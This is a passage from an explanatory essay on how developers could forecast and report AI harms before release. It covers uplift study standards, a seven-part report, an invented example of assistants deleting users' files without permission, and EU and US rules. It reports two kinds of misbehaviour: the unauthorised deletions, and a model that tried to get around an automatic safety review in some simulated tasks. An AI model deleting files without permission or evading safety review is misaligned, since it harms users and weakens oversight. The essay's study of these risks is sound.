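*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for studies of "uplift", meaning people's performance with the model divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. Because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, it recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, for instance a fivefold improvement. It also recommends that evaluators register their plans in advance. To conclude that a model is safe, an evaluator should use an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable effect beforehand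 and requires data that exclude anything larger.

Forecasting is still useful for the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest two forecasts that researchers can score. One uses results on a stand-in task to predict results on similar tasks, and they suggest checking this prediction before relying on the task. The other uses trials of older models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and they propose running new human trials when the prediction looks worrying.

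### What an evaluator should report

For harms that do occur often enough to count, the record of weed screening suggests a report with seven parts:

1. **The harm, the unit and the time window.** Mengesha and colleagues offer a template: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is whoever or whatever is at risk, O is what exposes them, R is the harmful event and T is the period. Much of the disagreement between weed studies came from leaving one of these vague.
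2. **The base rate.** The evaluator says how many earlier releases crossed the line and how uncertain that share is.
3. **A middle outcome.** "Evaluate further" stands between releasing the model and withholding it, with a plan for what the further evaluation will be.
4. **A threshold tied to costs.** The developer publishes its estimates of B and L, which Pheloung's threshold left unstated, so that others can dispute them.
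5. **A history-only baseline.** The forecast appears beside the previous model's rate, as it did in the OpenAI study.
6. **A forecast fixed before release.** The developer files it with a dated public registry or an outside body. It can revise the forecast later, but it reports both versions.
7. **Hits and misses.** After the window closes, the developer publishes the observed rate for every harm it forecast, including those it got wrong. For a model it withheld, the entry is "unknown", because of selective verification.

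The fourth part will be the most contentious because companies and the public will disagree about how serious a harm is. Publishing a poor estimate of that is still better than setting a threshold that relies on an unstated one.

### An invented release

This example is invented. A company plans to replace its assistant A with a new one, B. Both can edit and delete files on a user's computer, and the harm is deleting a file without permission. The company wants to know how many tasks per million end in an unauthorised deletion from day 8 to day 21 after release, counting only tasks in which the assistant can edit files.

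Three of the company's last 12 releases exceeded the limits it had set for them, a base rate of 25%. With so few releases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. A test that passed every model would have been right nine times out of 12, so 75% accuracy would not show that a test can predict which releases will exceed their limits.

The limit for B comes from costs. An unauthorised deletion costs $200 on average, and B is worth $10,000 more than A for every million tasks. A makes 40 unauthorised deletions per million tasks. Switching to B therefore pays if:

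(B's rate − 40) × $200 < $10,000

This is true when B's rate is below 90 per million. The company's earlier forecasts were nearly always within a factor of two of the real rate. Before testing, it therefore decides to release B if the forecast is below 45, withhold it if the forecast is above 180, and evaluate it further if the forecast is in between.

The company then replays 500,000 recent tasks through B with simulated files. B makes 30 unauthorised deletions, or 60 per million. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 40 to 86 per million, which is all below 90. Allowing for the usual error in the company's forecasts widens the range to 30–120, which includes 90, so the result is "evaluate further".

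The company gives B to 2% of users for a week, with automatic backups so they can recover anything it deletes. In a million real tasks, B makes 66 unauthorised deletions, with a range of 51 to 84. The company files a revised forecast of 66 beside the original 60 and releases B to everyone. During the two-week window, users give B 100 million tasks. The company checks a random 2 million of them and finds 150 unauthorised deletions.

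| Forecast | Deletions per million tasks | Observed rate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 40 | 1.9 |
| Replay of old tasks | 60 | 1.25 |
| Trial with 2% of users | 66 | 1.1 |
| Observed after release | 75 | – |

B stayed below 90, so the company records a hit. It also reports that both of its forecasts were too low, an error worth correcting if it happens again. On these figures, B made about 3,500 more unauthorised deletions than A would have. Those deletions cost $700,000, while B's extra benefits were worth $1 million.

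The result depends on the company's estimate that the average deletion cost $200. If the cost had been $300, the limit would have been about 73, and the same release would have counted as a miss. Anyone who thinks the company undervalued users' files can redo the calculation, because the company published it.

### What developers already have to do

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof. The code's safety chapter covers some of the seven parts.

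| Part of the report | What developers agree to under the Code |
|---|---|
| Harm, unit and window | Write scenarios for each systemic risk; no standard unit or window |
| Base rate | Estimate probability and severity, but a label such as "moderate" is enough |
| Middle outcome | If the risk is unacceptable, restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again |
| Threshold tied to costs | Set measurable risk tiers and justify them, with a safety margin; no estimate of costs |
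| History-only baseline | Compare test scores across versions of the model; no comparison of forecasts |
| Forecast before release | Send the risk estimates to the EU's AI Office by the release date, with a short delay allowed in some cases |
| Hits and misses | Monitor the model and report serious incidents; no scoring of earlier estimates |

The Code's firmest requirement is that companies define their risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose how much risk to accept, but that defining the tiers early stops them from relaxing the tiers when a launch is near. The rule covers thresholds but not predicted rates.

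Companies' own practice has mostly been narrower. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such efforts remain voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The first part of the report would have to start with that list.

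OpenAI goes further than that in places. Its release summary for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real users and human testers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that in the simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra never tried to get around an automatic safety review, compared with 5% for Sol. These comparisons supply the history that a baseline needs. To complete the fifth and seventh parts, a developer would also state the rate it expects in real use and later publish the rate it found.

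American state laws add little to this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law and the New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be public. The unauthorised deletions in the invented example would fall outside both laws.

One clause of the Code comes close to requiring the missing record of forecast accuracy. When developers set their safety margin, they must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which they can do properly only if they have kept their old forecasts and compared them with what happened. The Code does not require them to publish the comparison, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is wide enough.
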